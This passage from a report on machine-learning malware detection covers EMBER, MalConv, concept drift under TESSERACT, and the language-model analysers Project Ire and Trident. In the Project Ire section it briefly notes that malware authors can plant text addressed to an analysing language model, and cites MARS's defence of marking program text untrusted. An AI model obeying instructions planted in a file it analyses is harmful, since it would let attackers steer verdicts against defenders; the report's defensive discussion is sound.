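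Anderson and Roth turned each description into 2,351 numbers and trained boosted decision trees on them. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about features, such as whether the file imports more than 40 functions, and each path through the questions ends in a number. Boosting adds up many trees:

new score = old score + learning rate × output of the next tree

Training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. If the trees so far give a malicious file a probability of 0.6, the error is 0.4, and the next tree should raise the file's score. Because a tree tests one feature after another, it can also express combinations that a single weighted sum cannot, such as sending texts without a message screen in the phone example. These tests are learned in training, but they use features that people chose.

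| | Boosted trees on EMBER features | MalConv on raw bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 hours, after 20 hours of preparing features | 10 days on two graphics processors |
| Numbers that training sets | Fewer than 10,000 | About 1 million |
| ROC-AUC | 0.99911 | 0.99821 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 1% | 98.2% | 97.3% |

(Raff and colleagues put MalConv's total at 134,632 numbers. That is hard to square with their own description, since 128 filters with 4,000 weights each already make 512,000, and the gates need as many again.)

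The trees did slightly better than MalConv on every measure, even though MalConv needed far more computation. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the trees caught about 800 more of the 100,000 malicious test files. Anderson and Roth had not tuned the trees, and they trained MalConv much as its designers recommended, so either might improve with more work.

Both results also make the detectors look better than they are. A file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, and as harmless only if none did. Anderson and Roth describe EMBER as relatively "easy" because it leaves out files on which the products disagree.

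### Why the designed features held up

Imports illustrate what expert knowledge adds. A PE file stores the names of imported functions in one place, and its headers point to them through a series of tables. EMBER's software follows these pointers and reports which functions the program uses. MalConv has to recognise the names as bytes wherever they appear, and it cannot follow a pointer from one window to another. *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (2019) points out that such networks treat all bytes alike, without information about structure, syntax or semantics.

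Pooling is probably a handicap too, because it leaves MalConv without the counts that a byte histogram keeps for the whole file. A byte-level network also gets little feedback during training. MalConv has one label for up to two million bytes, whereas a translation network can learn from its error on nearly every word.

Deep learning on raw bytes may still overtake features designed by people. Anderson and Roth thought in 2018 that this might happen within months or years. Newer networks have already overtaken MalConv. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) trained MalwareFormer, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), on the first 50,000 bytes of each file. On 30,233 test files, its recall was 98.6% at a false positive rate of 1.9%, compared with 95.2% at 3.6% for MalConv retrained on the same inputs. However, they did not compare MalwareFormer with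 boosted trees on designed features, and a false positive rate of 1.9% is far too high for an antivirus product.

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) still treats boosted trees on designed features as the reference detector. It also cites work in which language models pretrained on about 800,000 files reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.996 on decompiled code. Decompiled code is a tool's reconstruction of what the source code might have looked like, so this approach also depends on experts' knowledge of how programs work.

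A compromise is to have a computer search the training files for short byte patterns. *Hamm-Grams* (2026) allows wildcards in these patterns, as analysts do when they write signatures. It tested logistic classifiers with 10,000 patterns each on a later edition of EMBER, and the best used patterns of eight bytes with up to two wildcards. Analysts can read such patterns, but the patterns do not show what the matching bytes do.

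### EMBER2024 and the malware that antivirus products missed

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) worked with Anderson and Roth on *EMBER2024*, a much larger successor to EMBER. It describes 3,238,315 files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Files from the first 52 weeks are for training, and files from the last 12 are for testing.

Boosted trees trained on all the formats together had a recall of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%. (The paper gives their ROC-AUC as 0.9949 in one place and 0.9969 in another.) That recall is lower than the 98.2% in the 2018 test, but the two figures are not directly comparable. In the new dataset, a file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, so the dataset includes less obvious malware. For formats other than Windows programs, the trees also used only 696 features instead of 2,568.

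The most useful addition is a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files. None of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products flagged these files when they were first submitted, but at least five did when they rescanned the files a month or more later. The table compares results on the ordinary test set and the challenge set for detectors trained on one file format each, using PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes.

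| Format | Training and test files | PR-AUC, ordinary test | PR-AUC, challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win32 (32-bit Windows programs) | 1,920,000 | 0.999 | 0.665 |
| Win64 (64-bit Windows programs) | 640,000 | 0.999 | 0.465 |
| .NET (programs for a Microsoft platform) | 320,000 | 0.998 | 0.854 |
| APK (Android apps) | 256,000 | 0.988 | 0.237 |
| PDF documents | 64,000 | 0.993 | 0.784 |
| ELF (Linux programs) | 32,000 | 0.993 | 0.601 |

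Part of this large fall comes from the test's design. Half the files in the ordinary test are malicious, compared with about 2% when Joyce and colleagues combined the whole challenge set with the harmless test files. Rarer malware lowers precision, as the app store example showed, and therefore lowers PR-AUC. ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of malware, but it also fell, from 0.9969 to 0.9542 for the detector trained on all formats. This means a harmless file outscored a malicious one in 4.6% of pairs instead of 0.3%.

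Another of their tests confirms that the challenge files are harder. They combined the same harmless files with 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training data. Malware was even rarer in this test, at 0.9%, but PR-AUC was 0.899, against 0.572 for the challenge set. The detector has trouble with new families, but more trouble with malware that antivirus products missed at first.

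The result for Android apps is less certain. On the Android apps in the challenge set, the Android detector had a PR-AUC of only 0.237, while the detector trained on all six formats had 0.764. That part of the set has just 256 malicious apps, too few to conclude much about Android malware in general.

Even the challenge set may understate the difficulty. It contains only malware that several products eventually recognised, so it leaves out anything they still miss, as DREBIN's dataset does. Its files also come from all 64 weeks, including the training period. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the challenge files from the training data only if they came from the same week.

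### What the networks rely on

Because MalConv uses max pooling, each of the 128 numbers comes from a single window, and a researcher can look up where in the file that window lies. Raff and colleagues did this for 224 files. About 60% of the windows that counted towards "malicious" lay in the PE header, as did 58% of those that counted towards "harmless". The main code sections contained only 13% and 15%, respectively. They saw this as progress, because an earlier method based on exact byte sequences had taken almost all its information from the header.

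Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, used a more general technique called integrated gradients. It begins with a neutral input, here an empty file, and moves in small steps towards the real file. At each step it measures how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. The contribution of input i is

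(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope of the score with respect to xᵢ along the way

where x is the real file and x′ the empty one. The contributions add up to the difference between the two files' scores. Demetrio and colleagues found that the headers outweighed the code. MalConv even gave weight to parts of the DOS header, a leftover from Microsoft's old operating system that modern Windows ignores apart from two values.

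*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* used the same technique on 420 files and found a larger share for the code, which received just over half of the total for MalConv. The difference may be partly because Demetrio and colleagues added up positive and negative contributions, which can cancel out, while the later study squared them first. Even so, slack bytes, the unused space that a compiler leaves between sections, received 26% of the total for harmless files and 9% for malicious ones. All the harmless files came from a Windows 11 system folder, so the network may have been responding to the way Microsoft builds its programs.

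Attribution methods can also mislead. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) examines SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's score among its input features. A single cause, such as compression, can affect many features at once. If ten features carry exactly the same information and the detector uses only one, one version of SHAP still splits the credit equally among all ten.

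A more direct test is to change the kind of files a detector has to judge. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained detectors on a collection of 184,103 Windows files. When the harmless test files were built with familiar tools, MalConv had a recall of 99.9% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Canale then left harmless programs built with one set of tools out of the training files and tested the detectors on programs built with those tools. MalConv's ROC-AUC fell to 0.958, and its recall at a false positive rate of 1% fell to zero. Boosted trees on designed features still had a ROC-AUC of 0.9996 and a recall of 99.2%.

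A recall of zero is compatible with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. MalConv gave 18% of the unfamiliar harmless files a score above 0.999. To flag no more than 1% of harmless files, a defender would have to set the threshold so high that no malware reached it. Canale's paper is a single-author preprint, and its test would be worth repeating with other build tools. If the result holds, MalConv had learned which tools built the harmless programs in its training data, and treated unfamiliar tools as a sign of malware.

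Designed features do not rule out such shortcuts. Anderson and Roth tested an older detector from Adobe that used only seven features, and it wrongly flagged 53% of EMBER's harmless files. Most of its harmless training files came from Windows, so it may have learned to separate Windows components from everything else. Outdated training data could also explain the result.

### A sign of malware need not be what does the harm

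Packing can predict malware even though it does not make a program harmful. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which then unpacks itself in memory when it starts. Malware authors use packers to hinder static analysis, but many legitimate developers use them too, for instance to make their programs smaller. In both cases, the unpacked program does what it would have done if it had never been packed.

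MalwareFormer seems to have learned that packed files are malicious. Eljamal and Hendawi sorted its results by entropy and found that it wrongly flagged 14.2% of the harmless files with an entropy above 7, compared with 1.9% of harmless files overall. It missed only 0.08% of the malware in this high-entropy group. The error rates imply that only about 300 of the group's 5,011 files were harmless, so flagging every file would have been right 94% of the time. With so few harmless files, the false alarms barely lowered MalwareFormer's accuracy, which was higher in this group than in any other, at 99.06%.

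As with DREBIN's battery-level feature, a model can learn any feature that correlates with the "malicious" label, whether or not the feature is harmful. A header value may even be easier to learn than harmful code, since it can stay the same across programs whose code differs. The shortcut works as long as the feature still correlates with the label. It can fail when developers of harmless software change their tools, even if malware has not changed.

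Researchers have also deliberately misled learned detectors, including a commercial one in 2019. Defenders usually reply that such a detector should be only one of several safeguards. Anderson and Roth describe static detection as one layer of a security suite, valuable because it can stop a malicious file before it runs. This reply is reasonable if the layers miss different files, but sometimes they miss the same ones. Products that use signatures, heuristics and learned rules all initially missed the files in EMBER2024's challenge set. Monitoring programs as they run, discussed in the first section, is a more independent safeguard.

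## TESSERACT: testing a learned detector on malware newer than its training data

A company that trains a malware detector today will use it on programs that appear next month and next year. Many published tests are easier because they don't use only programs newer than the training data. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested Android malware detectors on newer apps, and one well-known detector's score fell by more than half. TESSERACT is also the name of the free software they released for running such tests.

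### How a random split uses the future

Researchers usually test a detector by shuffling all the samples and holding some back from training. In 10-fold cross-validation, a common version, they divide the samples into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

Suppose a malware family first appears in June 2016 and has 40 variants by December. A random 90/10 split puts about 36 of them in the training data and four in the test data. The detector recognises those four because it has trained on near copies. A detector in use in June 2016 would have had no copies to train on, so its recall on this family could be far lower than in the test. DREBIN reports a similar effect when whole families are withheld from training.

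The underlying problem is concept drift, the change over time in what malicious and harmless software looks like. Malware authors add functions, start new families and disguise their code in new ways. Harmless apps change too, for instance when a new version of Android adds functions. A random split mixes samples from all periods, so the training and test sets look alike and the score does not reflect the drift.

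### Three rules for a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- The malicious and harmless samples in each test period must come from the same dates, and the same should hold for the training data. If all the malware dates from 2013 and all the harmless apps from 2016, a detector can separate them by looking for functions that Android introduced in 2015, which have nothing to do with harm.
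- The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in real use.

The condition on the share of malware applies only to the test data. Developers can train on any mix. A larger share of malware in training makes a detector flag more apps, which raises recall and lowers precision.

EMBER and EMBER2024 meet TESSERACT's condition on the order of samples but probably not its condition on the share of malware, because half of their ordinary test files are malicious.

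Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates that between 6% and 18.8% of Android apps are malware, and settled on 10%. This is a hundred times the share in the earlier example of a store with one malicious app in a thousand, so precision in that store would be much lower than in their tests.

### What happened to the scores

TESSERACT uses 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a research collection of apps from Google Play and other markets. The apps date from January 2014 to December 2016, and 12,735 are malicious. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, and as harmless if none did. Apps flagged by one to three products, about 13% of AndroZoo, were left out, which probably made the test easier.

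The detectors included DREBIN and MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid records how often functions of one kind call functions of another and classifies apps with a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote.

The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. A detector with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.55. For the results in the table, 10% of the apps in the training data and 10% of those in the test data are malicious.

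| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split (10-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test includes apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps come from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In the last test, DREBIN missed 3,851 of the malicious apps, about half, and raised false alarms on 965 harmless apps, roughly 1.5% of them. Most of the decay therefore came from missed malware. This is awkward for a defender because a missed app raises no alarm to investigate.

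The MaMaDroid paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99, from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and test data, still training on older apps than they tested on, and obtained 0.94 for DREBIN and 0.96 for MaMaDroid. With that share of malware, a detector that flags every app has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Neither detector did noticeably better than that, so their high scores don't show that the drift had disappeared.

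### Area under time

A single F1 for two years of apps does not show when a detector started to fail. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate F1 for each month and summarise the curve with a measure they call area under time, or AUT. For N months with scores f(1) to f(N), it is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × sum of [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Each term is the average of the scores for two neighbouring months. If F1 is 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in four successive months, the averages are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and AUT is (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.65)/3 = 0.75. A detector that never makes a mistake has an AUT of 1.

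AUT makes detectors easy to compare, but very different curves can have the same AUT. A detector that stays at 0.75 for all four months also has an AUT of 0.75, but its owner has much less reason to worry about the fifth month.

Over the 24 test months, AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. A neural network using DREBIN's features reached 0.64. Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that the network's internal representation of an app might stay useful longer, while a linear model relies heavily on a few features that can go out of date. They added that they were not claiming this for deep learning in general.

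That caution turned out to be justified. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They again trained on 2014 and did not update the detectors afterwards. With a random split, F1 was 0.85 for DREBIN and 0.84 for the network. The AUT values for the later years were much lower:

| Test period | DREBIN | Neural network with DREBIN's features |
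|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The network was better only in 2016. On this evidence, deep learning with the same features does not degrade more slowly. Its weights are also harder to interpret. Both detectors' precision held up for about two years and then fell, so old detectors eventually miss more malware and more of their alarms are false.

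### Ten common errors

Random splits are one of several errors that make learned detectors look too good. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examines 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten such errors. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. The table lists the five most frequent errors.

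| Error | Meaning | Papers at least partly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The samples do not represent what the detector will face in use | 90% |
| Data snooping | Training relies on information that would not be available in practice, such as later samples | 73% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test ignores attacks on the detector itself | Over 50% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the detector under realistic conditions | Over 50% |
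| Inappropriate performance measures | For example, accuracy when malware is rare | Over 50% |

The other five were inaccurate labels, spurious correlations, using the test data to choose settings, weak or missing comparisons with simpler methods, and ignoring how rare attacks are. Each affected at least 17% of the papers. Every paper had at least three of the ten errors, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The DREBIN paper, which has the same first author, was among the 30.

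These percentages describe security research as a whole, since only six of the papers were about malware detection. They also depend on the reviewers' judgment. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 49 of 135 replied, and on average they agreed with 63% of the findings.

An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how two errors can combine. DREBIN's method partly learned which market an app came from, as it did in the later test by Chow and colleagues, and the address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When Arp and colleagues replaced malware from Chinese markets with malware from Google Play, the source of all the harmless apps, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a researcher who reported only accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

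The list is still in use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading it before designing an experiment. In the list, Arp and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote TESSERACT, warn against removing samples with uncertain labels from test data, but both versions of TESSERACT removed such samples.

### Keeping a detector up to date, and what it costs

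The obvious remedy is to add the latest samples to the training data every month and retrain the detector. The computing is usually affordable, but someone has to find out which new samples are malicious.

Active learning reduces this work by having experts label only the samples that should help training most. Pendlebury and colleagues chose the apps whose classifications were least certain, which for DREBIN are those closest to the boundary between malicious and harmless. Another option is rejection, in which the detector gives no verdict when its confidence is low and the app stays in quarantine until a person reviews it.

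The table shows TESSERACT's results for DREBIN over 24 months. The last column, added here, uses an estimate, cited in the paper, that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand.

| Remedy | AUT (F1) | Apps for people to check | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.577 | 0 | 0 |
| Label the least certain 1% each month | 0.708 | 709 | 9 |
| Label the least certain 5% each month | 0.782 | 3,589 | 45 |
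| Label the least certain 25% each month | 0.821 | 17,989 | 225 |
| Label every app each month | 0.818 | 71,988 | 900 |
| Quarantine uncertain apps, no retraining | 0.717 | 10,283 | 129 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the improvement of labelling all of them, and labelling 5% gave about 85%. This is a strong argument for active learning, but the method relies on the detector's uncertainty to choose which apps experts label. If a new malware family looks just like harmless apps, the detector will classify it as harmless with high confidence, and no expert will see it.

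Rejection has the same weakness, and it worked much less well for MaMaDroid. Quarantining 3,595 apps lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.317 to 0.280. For a version trained on data with a larger share of malware, rejection raised AUT from 0.527 to 0.683 but quarantined 24,390 apps, about a third of the total.

Changing the share of malware in the training data requires no extra labels. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised it from 10% to 25%, DREBIN's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.62, but false alarms more than doubled, from 965 to 2,156.

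All these results assume that correct labels are available immediately. Developers often take labels from antivirus products rather than from experts, and earlier research cited by Pendlebury and colleagues found that these verdicts take about a year to stabilize. A developer who waits for them always trains on malware that is at least a year old. In Kan and colleagues' test, DREBIN's AUT was 0.72 in the first year after training and 0.51 in the second, which gives a rough idea of how much performance a detector could lose because of the wait.

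A developer who doesn't wait will train on some wrong labels. At first, no antivirus product flagged the files in EMBER2024's challenge set, so a detector retrained that week would have learned to classify them as harmless. Language models that analyse suspicious programs, such as those in Project Ire and Trident (see the next section), might make early labels cheaper and more accurate.

### Deciding when to retrain

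Monthly retraining wastes effort if malware changes little for several months. A drift detector is meant to detect when retraining is necessary. It is most useful if it works without true labels, because those arrive late.

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared three such detectors in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. The best one overall used a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region where most of a batch of samples lies. The detector then counts how many samples in the next batch fall outside that region. Suppose 5 of 50 samples are outside at first, so the ratio of samples outside to samples inside is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 are outside, the ratio is 15/35, or 0.43. If this increase of 0.32 exceeds a threshold set by the developer, the classifier is due for retraining.

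The experiment used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families, sorted by date into batches of 50. Each batch had 30 apps for training and 20 for testing. Four types of classifier had to tell one family from another, for all 20 ordered pairs of families. The figures below are for a small neural network.

| Strategy | Average accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Train once, on the first batch | 82.5% | All |
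| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | None |
| Retrain when the one-class method signals drift | 94.9% | About 65% |
| Retrain when a clustering method signals drift | 94.8% | About 58% |
| Retrain when a statistical test signals drift | 93.8% | About 69% |

Avoiding two-thirds of the retraining would be worth losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. However, the classifiers only separated malware families from each other, so the study does not show how many harmless apps they would flag. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the classifiers on the test data, because they had too few samples for a separate tuning set, and they describe the resulting accuracies as an upper bound. The dates are also doubtful, since one family's earliest sample is dated January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale.

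A developer can see from a drift signal of this kind that something has changed, but not what. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) tried to show the change in a readable form. They trained a new decision tree for every two months of data and turned each tree into a list of rules, each a series of conditions joined by "and". To measure how much the rules relied on each feature, they counted each condition as 1 divided by the number of conditions in its rule, added up the counts for each feature, and scaled the totals to sum to 1.

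Suppose a list has two rules, "high entropy and few imports" and "high entropy". Entropy gets 0.5 from the first rule and 1 from the second, for a total of 1.5, and imports get 0.5 from the first. Scaled to sum to 1, these scores become 0.75 and 0.25. If the next tree gives entropy 0.50, imports 0.25 and a new feature 0.25, the classifier depends less on entropy than before, and an analyst can look up the rules responsible.

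Kalný and colleagues tested this on the six largest malware families among EMBER2024's Windows files, using ten of the 2,568 features. They checked whether changes in the rules correlated with changes in accuracy in the following period. When the trees separated one family from another, the best measure of rule change had an average correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy, ranging from 0.09 to 0.81 across the six families. Transcendent, an existing method that rejects samples unlike the training data, averaged 0.23 but did far better on one pair of families.

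When the trees had to separate malware from harmless files, the method did not work reliably. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. With two-week periods instead of two-month ones, the best average correlation was only 0.11. Each correlation is also based on few data points, since the dataset covers about sixteen months. A defender mostly needs to separate malware from harmless files, so neither of the 2026 studies yet offers a reliable signal for when to retrain.

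### How signatures age

Signatures also become outdated, as Cohen's toy virus showed. Kalný and colleagues note that packing, encryption and changes to code have made signatures less effective. An old signature still matches the files it was written for and rarely starts to flag harmless ones, but it covers a shrinking share of the malware in circulation.

A learned rule probably has an advantage over a fixed list of signatures in the first months after training. DREBIN, trained on apps from 2014, had an AUT of 0.72 on apps from 2015, while a list of signatures frozen at the end of 2014 would catch only new apps that contain an old pattern. The TESSERACT tests cannot settle this because the labels came from antivirus products, so testing those products' signatures would partly compare the products with themselves.

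Hand-written and learned rules both miss malware without warning, but the fix differs once someone finds the missed sample. With a signature, an analyst can see which bytes changed and add a new pattern without changing other verdicts. The developer of a neural network instead adds the sample to the training data and retrains. One sample among tens of thousands may not be enough to change the verdict on it, and the new weights may change verdicts on unrelated files.

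Retraining can also fix many misses at once, including variants that nobody has reported, whereas analysts have to write and test each signature. But because the weights change together, an update can introduce new errors. A developer should therefore test every update on a fixed set of older malware and harmless programs to check that it still classifies correctly what the previous version did.

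## Project Ire and Trident: language models that analyse suspicious programs

Unlike DREBIN, MalConv and the EMBER detectors, which turn a program into numbers and return a score, a language model takes text and returns text. It is trained mostly to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, which includes source code and articles about malware. It therefore learns a good deal about what software does before it is trained on any samples labelled "malicious". An analyst can give it decompiled code, or a report of what a program did in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and ask for a verdict with reasons.

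A language model can also call tools. When its output names a tool, such as a decompiler, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model's next step can then depend on that result, much as a human analyst's would. MalConv, by contrast, does the same calculation for every file.

The verdict still comes from a learned rule, stored in billions of weights that nobody can read. Accepting text as input also creates a new weakness, because a malware author can insert text addressed to the model into a program. To guard against this, *MARS* (Choi, 2026) marks all text taken from a program as untrusted and tells the model not to follow any instructions in that text.

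### Project Ire, step by step

In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a prototype that classifies software without human help. It receives a file with no information about where the file came from, and reverse engineers it, which means working out from the finished program what the program does. The process has six steps:

1. Automated tools identify the file type, its structure and the parts that deserve a closer look.
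2. Two analysis frameworks, angr and Ghidra, reconstruct the control flow graph, a map of which blocks of instructions can run after which others.
3. The language model goes through the key functions and summarises them, calling decompilers, sandboxes and a documentation search where it needs them.
4. Each result goes into a log, the "chain of evidence", which a reviewer can follow later.
5. A validator compares the claims in the report with this log, using statements written by Microsoft's own reverse engineers.
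6. The system writes a final report and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

One of the published reports is about a program that disables antivirus software. The report identifies a function that ends running processes whose names contain certain strings, and another that lists the process names of security products. An analyst can check both descriptions by reading the functions.

Ire also described a third function in this program as a possible defence against debugging, because it triggers two software interrupts. The validator flagged this claim as unsupported, and the report notes that it could not be confirmed. Ordinary Windows programs use one of the two interrupts, 0x29, to shut down immediately when they detect corrupted memory. Microsoft later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler rules.

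### Why recall fell from 0.83 to 0.26

Microsoft tested Ire twice. One test used public Windows drivers, programs that let Windows control a device and that run with far-reaching privileges. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. The other test used nearly 4,000 "hard-target" files that none of Microsoft's automated tools could classify and that were waiting for expert review. The last row of the table is calculated from the three above it.

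| | Public drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |
| Share of malware in the test | About 54% | About 55% |

The share of malware was about the same in both tests, so it cannot explain the difference. Selection probably explains much of it, because the only malware left in the queue was what the other tools could not recognise. The drivers may also have been unusually easy for a language model, because they were public and its training data could have included descriptions of them. Microsoft states that the hard files, by contrast, were created after the models' training ended.

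Another possible cause is that Ire needs proof before it calls a file malicious, so it passes many files in which it finds none. Microsoft writes on its *Project Ire* web page that the validator makes the system "stop at the evidence boundary rather than overclaim". The company has not published a breakdown of the misses, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed.

For 4,000 files, the figures imply about 580 correct detections, 70 false alarms and 1,640 missed malicious files. Catching 580 files that every other tool had left undecided is useful. But Ire would have called about 3,350 files benign, of which only 1,710 were harmless and nearly half were malware. In this queue, an expert could act on Ire's alarms with some confidence but would still have to examine every file it cleared, about 84% of the total. If only 10% of the files were malicious, the same recall and false positive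 rate would give a precision of 42%.

Microsoft reports that Ire was the company's first reverse engineer, human or machine, to make a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular piece of malware from an advanced persistent threat (a well-resourced group that attacks chosen targets over a long time). Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security (*Project Ire*) that Ire had several times contradicted a human expert and been right. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the expert was right instead.

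There has been little public news since. In August 2026, Microsoft still stated on the project's web page that Ire "will ship" inside Microsoft Defender, its security software, under the name Binary Analyzer. The page includes the scores for the drivers but not those for the hard files. The website's record for Microsoft's *Project Ire* (2025), revised in June 2026, marks the project as active and lists no publications.

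### Trident: a language model that writes rules

*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model mainly to write detection rules. It starts from sandbox reports, which list events such as the processes a program started, the files it deleted and the Windows settings it changed. These reports vary in form and can be very long, so earlier neural detectors dropped rare events or cut the reports short. A current language model can process the whole report.

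Asking for a verdict directly produced too many false alarms. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview judged the reports of 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs and had a recall of 96.2% at a false positive rate of 8.8%. One harmless program, which carried a valid signature, got a "malicious" verdict partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. Saul and colleagues had Gemini turn this suspicion into a rule, which in plain words is:

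```
if the program changes the internet proxy settings
then flag the program
```

The rule flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless programs, or 2.3%. The behaviour it detects is unusual, but far too common in harmless software to justify an alarm. Anyone with a collection of harmless files can test a rule this way, which isn't possible with a verdict on a single file.

Saul and colleagues then had Gemini write rules for 4,307 malicious programs, which gave 13,998 rules. They kept a rule only if it ran properly, matched the program it came from and flagged none of the 7,006 harmless programs, which left 8,648 rules. Many described the same behaviour, so a clustering program sorted them by name into 2,396 groups, most containing a single rule. The system labels a new program harmless if no group matches it and malicious if more than six do. If one to six groups match, Gemini classifies the program from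 the report.

Although each rule had passed the check without a false alarm, the rules together flagged 1.6% of the harmless programs that appeared later. A check can miss a rule's very low false-alarm rate, and these rates add up across many rules. For example, a rule that flags one harmless program in 100,000 has a 93% chance of passing a check on 7,006 programs, but 2,396 independent rules like it would together flag about 2.4% of harmless programs. Letting Gemini decide the doubtful cases reduced the measured rate from 1.6% to 0.24%.

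The full Trident system takes a majority vote among the rules, Gemini and boosted trees trained on EMBER's features. To save money, it queries Gemini only if the rules and the trees disagree.

### A year of newer malware

The test used BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs labelled with the date each first appeared. Saul and colleagues obtained sandbox reports for 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless programs. They trained on programs from September 2019 and earlier and tested on those from the following twelve months, the first of which they also used to choose settings. The last column, added for this report, gives the precision if one program in a thousand were malicious.

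| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone (1,000 reports) | 96.2% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 5.6% |
| Neurlux, a neural network for sandbox reports | 92.5% | 0.97% | 8.7% |
| Rules, with Gemini for doubtful cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 28% |
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 93.6% | 0.10% | 48% |
| The same trees, retrained every month | 95.8% | 0.08% | 55% |
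| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 76% |

Trident did better than the conventional detectors on both measures. Its false positive rate comes from only about ten programs in the whole test, so the 76% is rough. Averaged over the year, the rules with Gemini had the same recall as the boosted trees but more than twice as many false alarms.

The averages don't show the effect of concept drift, the subject of the TESSERACT section. The trees' F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, while Trident's started and ended at 0.975. In September 2020, the trees missed 15% of the malware from families they had trained on and 27% of the malware from new families. The rules with Gemini missed 3% and 17%, respectively. For the first eight months, though, the trees had missed less malware from known families than the rules had.

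Saul and colleagues attribute this to how easily an attacker can change what each method relies on. Adding useless code changes a file's size and byte counts, which the trees use. Finding a new way to survive a restart or hide a file takes more work, and new malware families often reuse old techniques. The rules fail when the malware detects the sandbox or crashes, leaving little in the sandbox report. The trees don't need the program to run, so each method can catch malware that the other misses.

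Gemini's training ended in January 2025, years after the test programs appeared. Its training data may have included information about malware from 2020, even when it was writing rules from 2019 samples. That would break TESSERACT's condition that training data must be older than test data. Saul and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with malware first seen in 2026. Rules written from 4,307 samples detected 93.9% of 589 others, close to the 94.2% in the main test.

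The researchers conclude that leaked knowledge does not explain their results. That seems right for recall on malware of the same period. But the samples used to write the rules and those used to test them all came from 2026, so the experiment cannot show how such rules age. It also did not measure false alarms, because the researchers could not collect new harmless files. The claim that the rules resist drift therefore rests on the older data, where leaked knowledge may have given Gemini an advantage that no defender in 2019 could have had.

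### Readable rules with many false alarms

Analysts already write rules by hand in standard formats such as YARA, which matches strings and byte patterns in files, and Semgrep, which matches patterns in the structure of source code. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents RuleLLM, a tool that uses a language model to write rules in both formats. It targets packages of Python code that developers download and build into their own software.

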